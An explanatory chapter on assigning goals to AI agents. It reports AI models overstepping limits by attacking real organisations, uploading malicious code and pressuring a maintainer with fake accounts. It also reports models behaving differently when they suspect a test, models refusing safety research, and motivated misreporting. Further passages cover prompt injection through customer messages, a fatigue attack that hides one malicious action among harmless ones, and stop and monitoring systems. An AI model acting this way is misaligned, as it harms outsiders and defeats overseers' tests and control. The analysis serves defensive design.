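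A sensor can detect dust, but a wrongly refused refund looks like any other refusal until somebody examines the claim. To monitor the refund model, staff therefore have to check a random sample of its decisions. At 20 checks a day, checking 6,146 decisions would take about ten months, and by then the shop may well be using a different model.

### Braking for children

The simulated car from the previous section shows how test results and obstacles are related. Bennaceur and colleagues used YOLOv5, a widely available detection model trained to recognise people on a general collection of photographs. With the weather and clothing contrast held constant, the model detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to make the car brake.

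They treated the failures as evidence of obstacles in the goal model. One obstacle, a pedestrian who looks too small in the image, blocks the goal of detecting pedestrians. Another, bad weather, contradicts the assumption that the pedestrian is visible. The two obstacles need different repairs, and the team tried several.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger version of the detection model | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
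| Fine-tune the model on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Fine-tune the model on 50 of its own failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |

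Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the larger model's slower processing. A car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so there was probably another cause as well.

The change from 100% to 8% is far too large to be luck, but the 8% is very uncertain. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true collision rate is about 1% to 26%. If the 0% after fine-tuning also came from 25 runs, the true rate there could be as high as 11%. The team's original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

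These rates apply only to the scenarios that the team had found difficult. Estimating how often the car would hit somebody on a real street also requires knowing how often those scenarios occur, as van Lamsweerde's calculation required the proportion of crews in unfamiliar areas. If one pedestrian in ten were a child, a collision rate of 8% for children would add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Reporting that smaller figure would be wrong for this goal, and Cailliau's worst-case definition would retain the 8% figure.

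A repair can also make an agent worse at meeting another goal. When the team changed the model and its thresholds to detect children more reliably, the car braked unnecessarily more often, which conflicts with the goal of a smooth ride. A test that counted only collisions would have shown the improvement but not the extra braking.

Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covers one learned component in a simplified example, and a simulator may not reproduce real weather or cameras. No actual stakeholders took part, so nobody outside the team judged which failures were acceptable. The researchers grouped the failures by hand. They did not compare their method with an ordinary requirements process, and they say the results do not separate the method's effect from that of standard repairs such as fine-tuning. Simply retraining the model on more examples of children might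 have worked as well.

### Competence by kind of task

The detector did well with adults and badly with children. General-purpose models are similarly uneven across kinds of work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. It argues for measuring a profile of a model's abilities instead of relying on one overall score.

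OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users (see also Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The 46% figure is therefore little help in deciding whether a person or an agent should write that code.

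The average also depends on which tasks people choose to give the agents. If researchers stopped assigning the coding tasks that the agents usually fail, the average would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

The figures also go out of date quickly. The overall rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. A team that rejected an agent for a leaf goal in the spring has reason to test again in the autumn, because its measurements will be out of date and a better agent may be available.

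An overall score can even fail to show which of two models is better for a job. Two models might score the same on an index of benchmarks that contains nothing like a refund claim, yet one might decide 97% of the shop's claims correctly and the other only 90%. An average grade also doesn't give the probability that an agent meets its goal. If staff mark an agent's written reports out of 100, a report that earns 80 may still fail to meet the goal, so the agent could average 80 and never meet its goal.

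The time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

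The horizon is useful for tracking progress, but an analyst cannot treat it as a threshold and assign an agent every goal that would take a person less than 27 hours. At the horizon, the agent fails half the time, and a chain of five such goals would succeed in about 3% of cases.

Choosing shorter tasks raises the success rate, but the horizon alone does not determine by how much. Suppose the odds of success double whenever the task length halves. At 27 hours the odds are 1 to 1. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, so the tasks would have to be one-nineteenth as long, or about 85 minutes. A 99% rate would require tasks of about 16 minutes. If the odds improved more slowly as tasks got shorter, the tasks would have to be shorter still.

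The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but assigning responsibility to an agent depends on the horizon of the model it uses.

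Finally, the horizon measures task length, but many leaf goals are difficult for other reasons. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A member of staff can decide a refund claim in a few minutes, hundreds of times less than 27 hours, but the shop can't infer from this whether a model would decide 90% of claims correctly or 99%. It could find out by testing the model on 300 old claims.

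## Judging whether a learned agent will do what it was assigned

Finding no failures in 300 old claims supports a failure rate of at most about 1%, provided the refund model treats new claims as it treated the old ones. That assumption is fair if the model's only weakness is competence, because a model that confuses dates will confuse them in a test too. But if the model is pursuing something other than the shop's goal, it may do well in the test and behave differently afterwards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave given the chance than to test what it can do.

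### Failures that a success rate hides

Two models might each get 1% of the old claims wrong. One errs at random, so it will get about 1% of next year's claims wrong too. The other pays an invalid claim whenever the customer threatens to post a bad review, and 1% of the old claims were of that kind. Once customers learn that threats work, its failure rate could rise many times over.

A model may also react to signs that a case is a test. Let *f* be its failure rate on claims it takes to be real, and *r* the share of test claims that it recognises as tests and decides correctly. The test then measures

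(1 − r) × f

If *f* is 10% and *r* is 90%, the measured failure rate is 1%, but the rate for real customers is 10% (assuming the model never mistakes a real claim for a test). Testing 30,000 claims instead of 300 would estimate the 1% rate more precisely, but it would not reveal the 10% rate.

UK AISI faced this problem when it tested whether two of Anthropic's Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

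### Four kinds of non-compliance

The table shows four ways in which the refund model could fail to comply.

| Kind | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the goal | The model counts the 30 days from delivery, but the shop counts them from purchase | Define the goal more clearly |
| Pursuing a proxy | The model pays customers who seem likely to complain, because its training rewarded customer satisfaction | Change the training, or use another agent |
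| Exceeding its limits | The model edits the returns record so that a claim qualifies | Remove its access to the record |
| Following someone else's instructions | The model approves a claim because the customer's message tells it to | Make payment depend on something the customer cannot write |

An agent that has learned a proxy for its goal can pass any test in which the two call for the same decisions. If none of the 300 old claims was an invalid claim from an angry customer, a model that aims to please customers could score 100%. It can be even harder to detect that an agent exceeded a limit by counting its successes, because exceeding the limit may be how it met its goal. There is also a risk that a language model will follow a customer's instructions. It receives both its orders and its data as text, so the customer controls part of the input from which it works out what to do.

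An agent can also refuse a goal outright. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants, but two of the models frequently refused to help with safety research. Refusal is easier to manage than other kinds of failure because the analyst can see it and give the goal to another agent.

A wrongly paid claim looks the same whichever of the four kinds caused it. To find the cause, the shop can change one thing and run the claim again. If a clearer definition of the 30 days stops the mistake, the model had probably misread the goal. Investigators used this approach on a much larger scale after AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026.

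### A false belief about the world

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Each happened during an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The exercises therefore relied on a false domain property, namely that every system the model could reach was simulated. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

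Described this way, the incidents resemble the lift with worn brakes, which behaves as specified, although the world no longer matches the description. Anthropic first gave a similar explanation but changed its mind after studying three of the incidents in depth. The models involved differed in ways that affect which remedy to choose.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope because it had the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. When the investigators replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model mainly misread the goal, but it was reckless because it hardly checked its assumption.

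An internal research model lost access to its target when the target machine shut down automatically. The model tested whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and attacked unrelated systems nearby. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, because in replays from that point the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

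Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. During the run, the model clearly treated about 1% of the evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet. When the investigators showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems.

The investigators then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Telling it plainly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A false belief alone therefore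 does not explain its behaviour, because its actions mostly stayed the same when its statements about the world changed.

### Acting against its own answer

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during UK AISI tests that deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but one model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts that model's rate at 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

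*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model knew what it was doing. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers edited the summary to add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it about the attack.

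With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

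Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. Ordinary reasoning errors would be expected to support the opposite conclusion some of the time. The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they say their evidence for this is indirect.

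The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties for not going further, so it might attack where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, as a compliant agent should. But the reasoning of Anthropic's recent models also often included the suspicion that the exercise was a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

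All these results come from cybersecurity challenges in which people had told the models to break into something and had turned off some of the models' safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and the results do not suggest that a refund model would attack the shop's suppliers, but they are a reason for the shop not to treat a model's correct answer about a rule as evidence that it will follow the rule.

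### Obstacles and anti-goals

Goal methods have one technique for accidental failures and another for attacks. Van Lamsweerde defines an obstacle O to a goal G by three conditions:

- O and the domain properties together imply that G fails.
- The domain properties do not rule O out.
- Some possible behaviour of the environment of the agents in charge of G brings O about.

None of the conditions involves intention, so an obstacle can be an accident or an attack. But analysts usually find obstacles by asking what an agent needs to succeed, and the natural remedy is to supply it, such as a better map for a lost ambulance crew. The clarifications about the maintainer gave Mythos 5 what it seemed to lack, and it continued anyway.

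For attacks, van Lamsweerde adds anti-goals, the goals of an attacker. The analyst negates a security goal, then refines the negation by asking how someone could bring it about. Refinement stops at conditions the attacker can monitor and control, just as ordinary refinement stops at goals an agent can realize.

Suppose the shop's goal is to pay only for goods that have come back. A dishonest customer has the anti-goal of getting paid while keeping the goods. The customer can achieve this if the model accepts a false statement that the goods are in the post, or if it follows an instruction in the customer's message. Refinement can stop there because the customer controls the message. The countermeasure is to make payment depend on a warehouse scan, which the customer does not control. Anti-goals suit this case well because the customer has the hostile purpose and the model is only the means.

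They fit less well when a model exceeds its limits on its own. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given. The harm to outsiders was a side effect of how the models pursued those goals, so an analyst who asked which agent wanted that harm would not have found one.

An analyst could adapt the two techniques by starting from the agent's assigned goal G and looking for a history that satisfies

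G ∧ Dom ∧ ¬A

where A is another goal that the system must meet. In such a history, the agent succeeds at its own goal by breaking A. The rule for where to stop comes from anti-goals: the analyst considers everything the agent can monitor and control, whether or not it seems likely to misuse it. If G is that no claim is still open at the end of the day, and A is that the returns record is accurate, a model that can edit the record has an easy way to meet G and break A. This search requires no theory of what the model wants, but it only covers goals that somebody has thought to write down.

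### The principal-agent problem

Economists have studied a similar difficulty between people. In the principal-agent problem, a principal hires an agent who has different interests and whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. The taxi driver who takes a longer route to increase the fare is an example. The usual solution is to design the agent's pay so that the action the principal wants is also the best one for the agent. If the agent's pay w depends on the result x, and an action a costs the agent c(a), the desired action a\* must satisfy

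E[w(x) | a\*] − c(a\*) ≥ E[w(x) | a] − c(a)

for every other action a, where E is the expected value. The contract must also leave the agent at least as well off as turning down the job. If the long route earns the driver £6 more, a £10 bonus for catching the train will be enough as long as the short route raises the chance of catching it by more than 60 percentage points.

Part of this applies to learned agents too. The shop can't see everything the model does, and training resembles a contract because it rewards results developers can measure. Economists have long known that when employers pay for the measurable part of a job, workers put less effort into the rest. This pattern fits the suspicion that training rewarded Mythos 5 more for finishing tasks than for respecting other people's systems.

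The comparison also has limits. Pay influences a person who already has interests, while training helps form whatever aims a model has. Once the shop is using a model with fixed connections, nothing plays the role of w(x), because the model doesn't lose a bonus when it pays a bad claim. The theory also suggests that agents will do too little work or serve themselves, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, all in pursuit of the assigned goal.

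Economic models also typically assume that the agent has consistent beliefs, but Mythos 5 often changed its stated beliefs when questioned. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

### Whether training can make an agent comply

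If the shop can't pay the model to comply, the model's developer may still be able to train it to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence, from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own test cases could therefore raise the model's score without making the model more compliant.

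Anthropic's investigation of the incidents supports the same conclusion. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the 100 scenarios used by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two tests measure different behaviors, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest how much a compliance rate can depend on the test.

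Lindsey (2026), writing from inside the same company, is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that training can carry over to a very different situation but not that it always will. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check.

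A developer may also base its overall safety claim on something other than compliance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It combines claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely serious misalignment is, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

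If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, the safety argument has to be made again for each more capable model. The shop can control what the model has access to, but not how capable the next version will be.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent intends

Not every leaf goal needs a limit of this kind. If mistakes are cheap, visible and easy to reverse, the shop can rely on a measured success rate and correct the failures. A limit that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation is needed when the model could do lasting harm or harm outsiders, or when breaking a rule would help it meet its goal. In the shop, the goals might divide like this:

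| Leaf goal | What a non-compliant model could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming messages by topic | Put some in the wrong queue | None, because staff can move them |
| Decide whether a claim is valid | Pay invalid claims | A payment program caps each refund and the daily total |
| Keep the returns record accurate | Make invalid claims look valid | Only the warehouse scanner can write to the record |
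| Tell the customer the decision | Make promises or contact strangers | A mail program sends approved wording to the address on the order |

The returns record needs the strictest limit because the payment decision relies on it, even though editing the record does no harm in itself. The analyst should therefore assign the goal for this record to the scanner rather than the model.

An instruction to the model is not a limit in this sense. In replays run by Anthropic's investigators, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time if a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Instructions are still worth writing, since it never stopped without a reminder. According to Cyber Daily, UK AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told about such limits.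 In KAOS terms, the testers had relied on an expectation that nobody had written down.

The shop can also give the model a permitted way to give up. UK AISI's tasks had no apparent solution because of a configuration error, and Anthropic's research model started looking elsewhere after its target had shut down. Both are cases of external unachievability, where circumstances prevent an agent from meeting its goal. When Anthropic's investigators told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. If the model had already begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The refund model's goal of settling every claim within a day should have an exception for claims with missing records, which the model can pass to staff.

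An exit helps only if the model takes it, so the limits are still needed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In Anthropic's exercises, the lack of internet access was supposed to prevent harm, but it was only stated in the instructions and the network did not enforce it. A limit is therefore also a leaf goal, which somebody has to assign to an agent that can enforce it, such as a firewall or a payment program, and then test by trying to cross it.

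## Assigning the supervision of an AI agent to people

The shop's payment program limits what the refund model can do, but it passes refunds over £50 to a member of staff, who also gets claims with missing records. That person has a supervision goal, a leaf goal to detect another agent's failures and correct them in time. Analysts can easily write this goal down as "a human checks it" and then forget about it.

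Written like any other goal, supervision has the form

Failure ⇒ ◊≤d Corrected

where d is the time between the agent's failure and the harm it causes. The supervisor has to notice the failure, decide what to do and act, so

notice + decide + act ≤ d

Designers can often lengthen d more easily than they can make people faster. If the payment program holds every large refund until the next morning, d grows from seconds to hours.

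### Five reasons why a reviewer may be unable to supervise

The realizability test applies to a reviewer as much as to a pump controller, and each of its five conditions has a human case.

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The script could contain any code, so the developer can monitor the command but not its effects, which is a lack of monitorability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. One remedy is an image of those effects, like the high-water signal in the mine. A tool could run the script on a copy of the files and list what changed. This adds an accuracy goal, because the list helps only if the script makes the same changes to the real files.

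A reviewer who sees the failure must also be able to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs the model checks a job's permission whenever the job requests more output, and refuses the request if the job is marked as stopped. The delay in stopping a job comes from a layer that stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

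This is good controllability, but the 35 seconds cover only the last of the three times, after somebody or something has noticed the problem and decided to intervene. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm before the process is halted. If staff used the full 30 minutes, the decision would take about 50 times as long as the stop. For more serious alerts, the monitor can pause a job itself. Stopping the output also does not undo what the agent has already done. It would not have removed Mythos 5's malicious code from the machines that had installed it.

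A reviewer told to approve only actions that will do no harm has a goal that refers to the future. The anticipation tactic replaces the prediction with a fact the reviewer can check now, for example that a backup from today exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. The synchronization problem also applies, because a reviewer who reads a log of completed actions can't prevent any of them. A program therefore has to hold each action until the reviewer answers.

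When a supervision goal is externally unachievable, the usual reason is that the agent makes too many requests. An agent that asks for approval 300 times in a two-hour session leaves the developer 24 seconds for each request and no time for other work. In 80 of the 290 reports about users' files, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The analyst can limit the goal to risky actions or cap the number of requests.

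"Staff will review the alert" is a case of unbounded achievement because it has no deadline, so staff can put off the review indefinitely without failing the goal. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a deadline and specifies what happens if nobody meets it.

### How well people review

A person can be an unreliable supervisor even when the supervision goal is realizable. Psychologists have studied this problem since Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948. People spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Someone who supervises a reliable agent also has to watch for rare events. For example, the refund model's reviewer might have to find one wrong decision in every 100 claims.

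People also tend to accept a machine's answer, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only about 45% of the time.

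*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check AI agents, both by reading the code an agent writes and by approving the actions it takes while writing it, such as running a command or opening a file. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A developer who reads code carefully might therefore still let an agent open a file of passwords, which would leave no trace in the code.

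In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Warning reviewers about the dangers may therefore not be enough. However, heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It relies on self-reports, and its sample was not meant to be representative. It also did not measure how many of the hasty approvals were mistakes.

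Approving without looking may be sensible if the developer monitors the agent in another way. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. But the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing information about the agent because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A 99% approval rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is right 99% of the time.

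More requests can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first C reviews and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A program scored 125 actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%.

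An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the program sends 88% of the harmless actions for review, the reviewer has done 44 reviews before the malicious action arrives. The formula gives r(44) = 0.62, so the attack succeeds about 38% of the time. If the program sends only 26% of the harmless actions, the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails.

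Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the simulation does not establish how many requests are too many. It is still a good reason to measure the reviewer's performance. The shop could mix 50 claims with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If the model wrongly accepts 3% of claims and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 0.6% get through. At a catch rate of 20%, 2.4% get through, which is not much better than the 3% without review.

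Evidence on automated monitoring is also limited. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, but only nine that evaluate it in live use. These systems detect problems largely automatically, but people still do considerable work to investigate and respond to them. An automatic monitor may therefore give people less to watch but still leave them with as much to decide.

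### Blame for a goal that nobody could meet

A reviewer with an impossible goal may still get the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

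One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve was closed, but the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and they received much of the blame. In KAOS terms, they lacked monitorability, because the light did not accurately show the valve's state.

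A moral crumple zone arises when an organisation makes someone accountable for a supervision goal that the person cannot realize. The five conditions are therefore a test of whether blame is fair. A reviewer who had the record, enough time and a working stop button, but never opened the claim, cannot argue that the goal was unrealizable. It is harder to judge a reviewer who could have caught any one of 300 errors but not all of them. Much of the accountability then belongs to whoever decided that one person should review so many claims.

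An organisation can settle some questions of responsibility for an AI agent in advance. Utah allows the company Nolla Health to run an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the AI and forbids it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. These clauses stop the company from shifting the blame to patients, but they do not specify how the company and a physician would share the blame if the physician approved a bad prescription.

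### When the agent must hand over

If people can't review everything, the analyst has to decide which cases reach them. In a Utah pilot run by the company Legion, an AI handles prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human review. A patient's request is the easiest to detect, because the other conditions depend on the AI recognising a medical problem.

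The shop could use similar rules:

| When to hand over | What detects it | What happens until a person answers |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is over £50 | Payment program | The payment waits |
| The day's refunds reach their limit | Payment program | All payments wait |
| The warehouse has no scan of the returned goods | Returns program | The claim stays open |
| The customer presses a button to ask for a person | Website | The model stops replying |
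| The model cannot decide | The model | The claim stays open |

Only the last rule relies on the model, so most of the handovers still happen if the model is incompetent or non-compliant. Every rule has a safe default if nobody answers, but the shop still needs a deadline for each rule, since leaving a valid claim open forever is also a failure. The person who takes over must receive the customer's messages, the order and a list of what the model has already done. A summary written by the model would not be enough, because it could contain the same mistake the person is supposed to find.

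Under fixed rules, a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions. One £40 refund is harmless, but the tenth to the same customer in a week probably isn't. The shop could add a rule for that case, but it couldn't anticipate every case.

### A gate based on regret

In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) propose a gate that responds as a situation gets worse. They build on KAOS and treat "regret" as a sign that some other available action would have been safer. Designers set the thresholds before the system runs. The gate then calculates an index called DRI from the agent's logs.

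The index has three parts. Persistence P depends on n, the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user:

P(n) = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

Sensitivity S combines how slowly the user responds compared with what is normal (L), how often the user refuses (R) and how often the user abandons the interaction (A):

S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A

The trust buffer T starts at 1 and shrinks after each action by a factor of 1 − 0.05 × DRI. The index is then

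DRI = min(1, P(n) × S / T)

In the example, an AI in a care home reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of 5, so L = 3. With R = 0.2 and A = 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, the index is about 0.27. After five, with T at 0.6, it is about 0.56. If nothing else changed, a sixth prompt would raise it to 0.65 and an eighth to 0.87.

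The response depends on the index and on "surprise", an observation that differs from every outcome in the goal model by more than a set margin. The standard thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Index | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6, without surprise | The agent carries on |
| Below 0.6, with surprise | The agent slows down, asks for more information or notifies a person |
| From 0.6 to 0.8 | The agent stops the action or switches to a safe mode |
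| 0.8 or more | A person takes over |

A high index triggers a response even without surprise, which should protect the resident if a sensor silently freezes. Almohammadi and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. A gate that relied only on surprise failed silently in 96% of runs and first intervened at step 72 on average. With the full index, no runs failed silently, and the first intervention came at about step 4. When they kept the trust buffer fixed, 34% of runs failed.

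These differences are large, but the comparison was easy, because a gate that relies on a sensor can hardly work when the sensor is frozen. The logs were also synthetic, so nobody knows whether the index would rise when a real resident was in danger.

The reported false-alarm rate of zero is even weaker evidence. An intervention counted as a false alarm only if the index was below the gate's own threshold, so interrupting a safe action did not count if the index was high enough. Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this. The gate was active in about a third of the steps, and if many of those interventions were unnecessary, they could tire out the people the gate is supposed to call.

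Another problem is that the index's inputs are mostly signs that the agent is annoying someone. Suppose the refund model pays invalid claims to customers who reply at the normal speed and never refuse anything. Then L = 1, R = 0 and A = 0. With T still at 1 and no repeated prompts, the index is 0.05, so the gate would let the model continue.

The team also applied the gate to AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios in which someone asks an AI agent to do something harmful with its tools. Only two of the seven models improved noticeably. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9%, a gain of 14 scenarios, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 95.5% to 100%. The other five models refused less than 7% of the tasks before the gate, and their rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The gate therefore did almost nothing for the models that most needed supervision. According to Almohammadi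 and colleagues, these models finished harmful tasks before the index reached the threshold.

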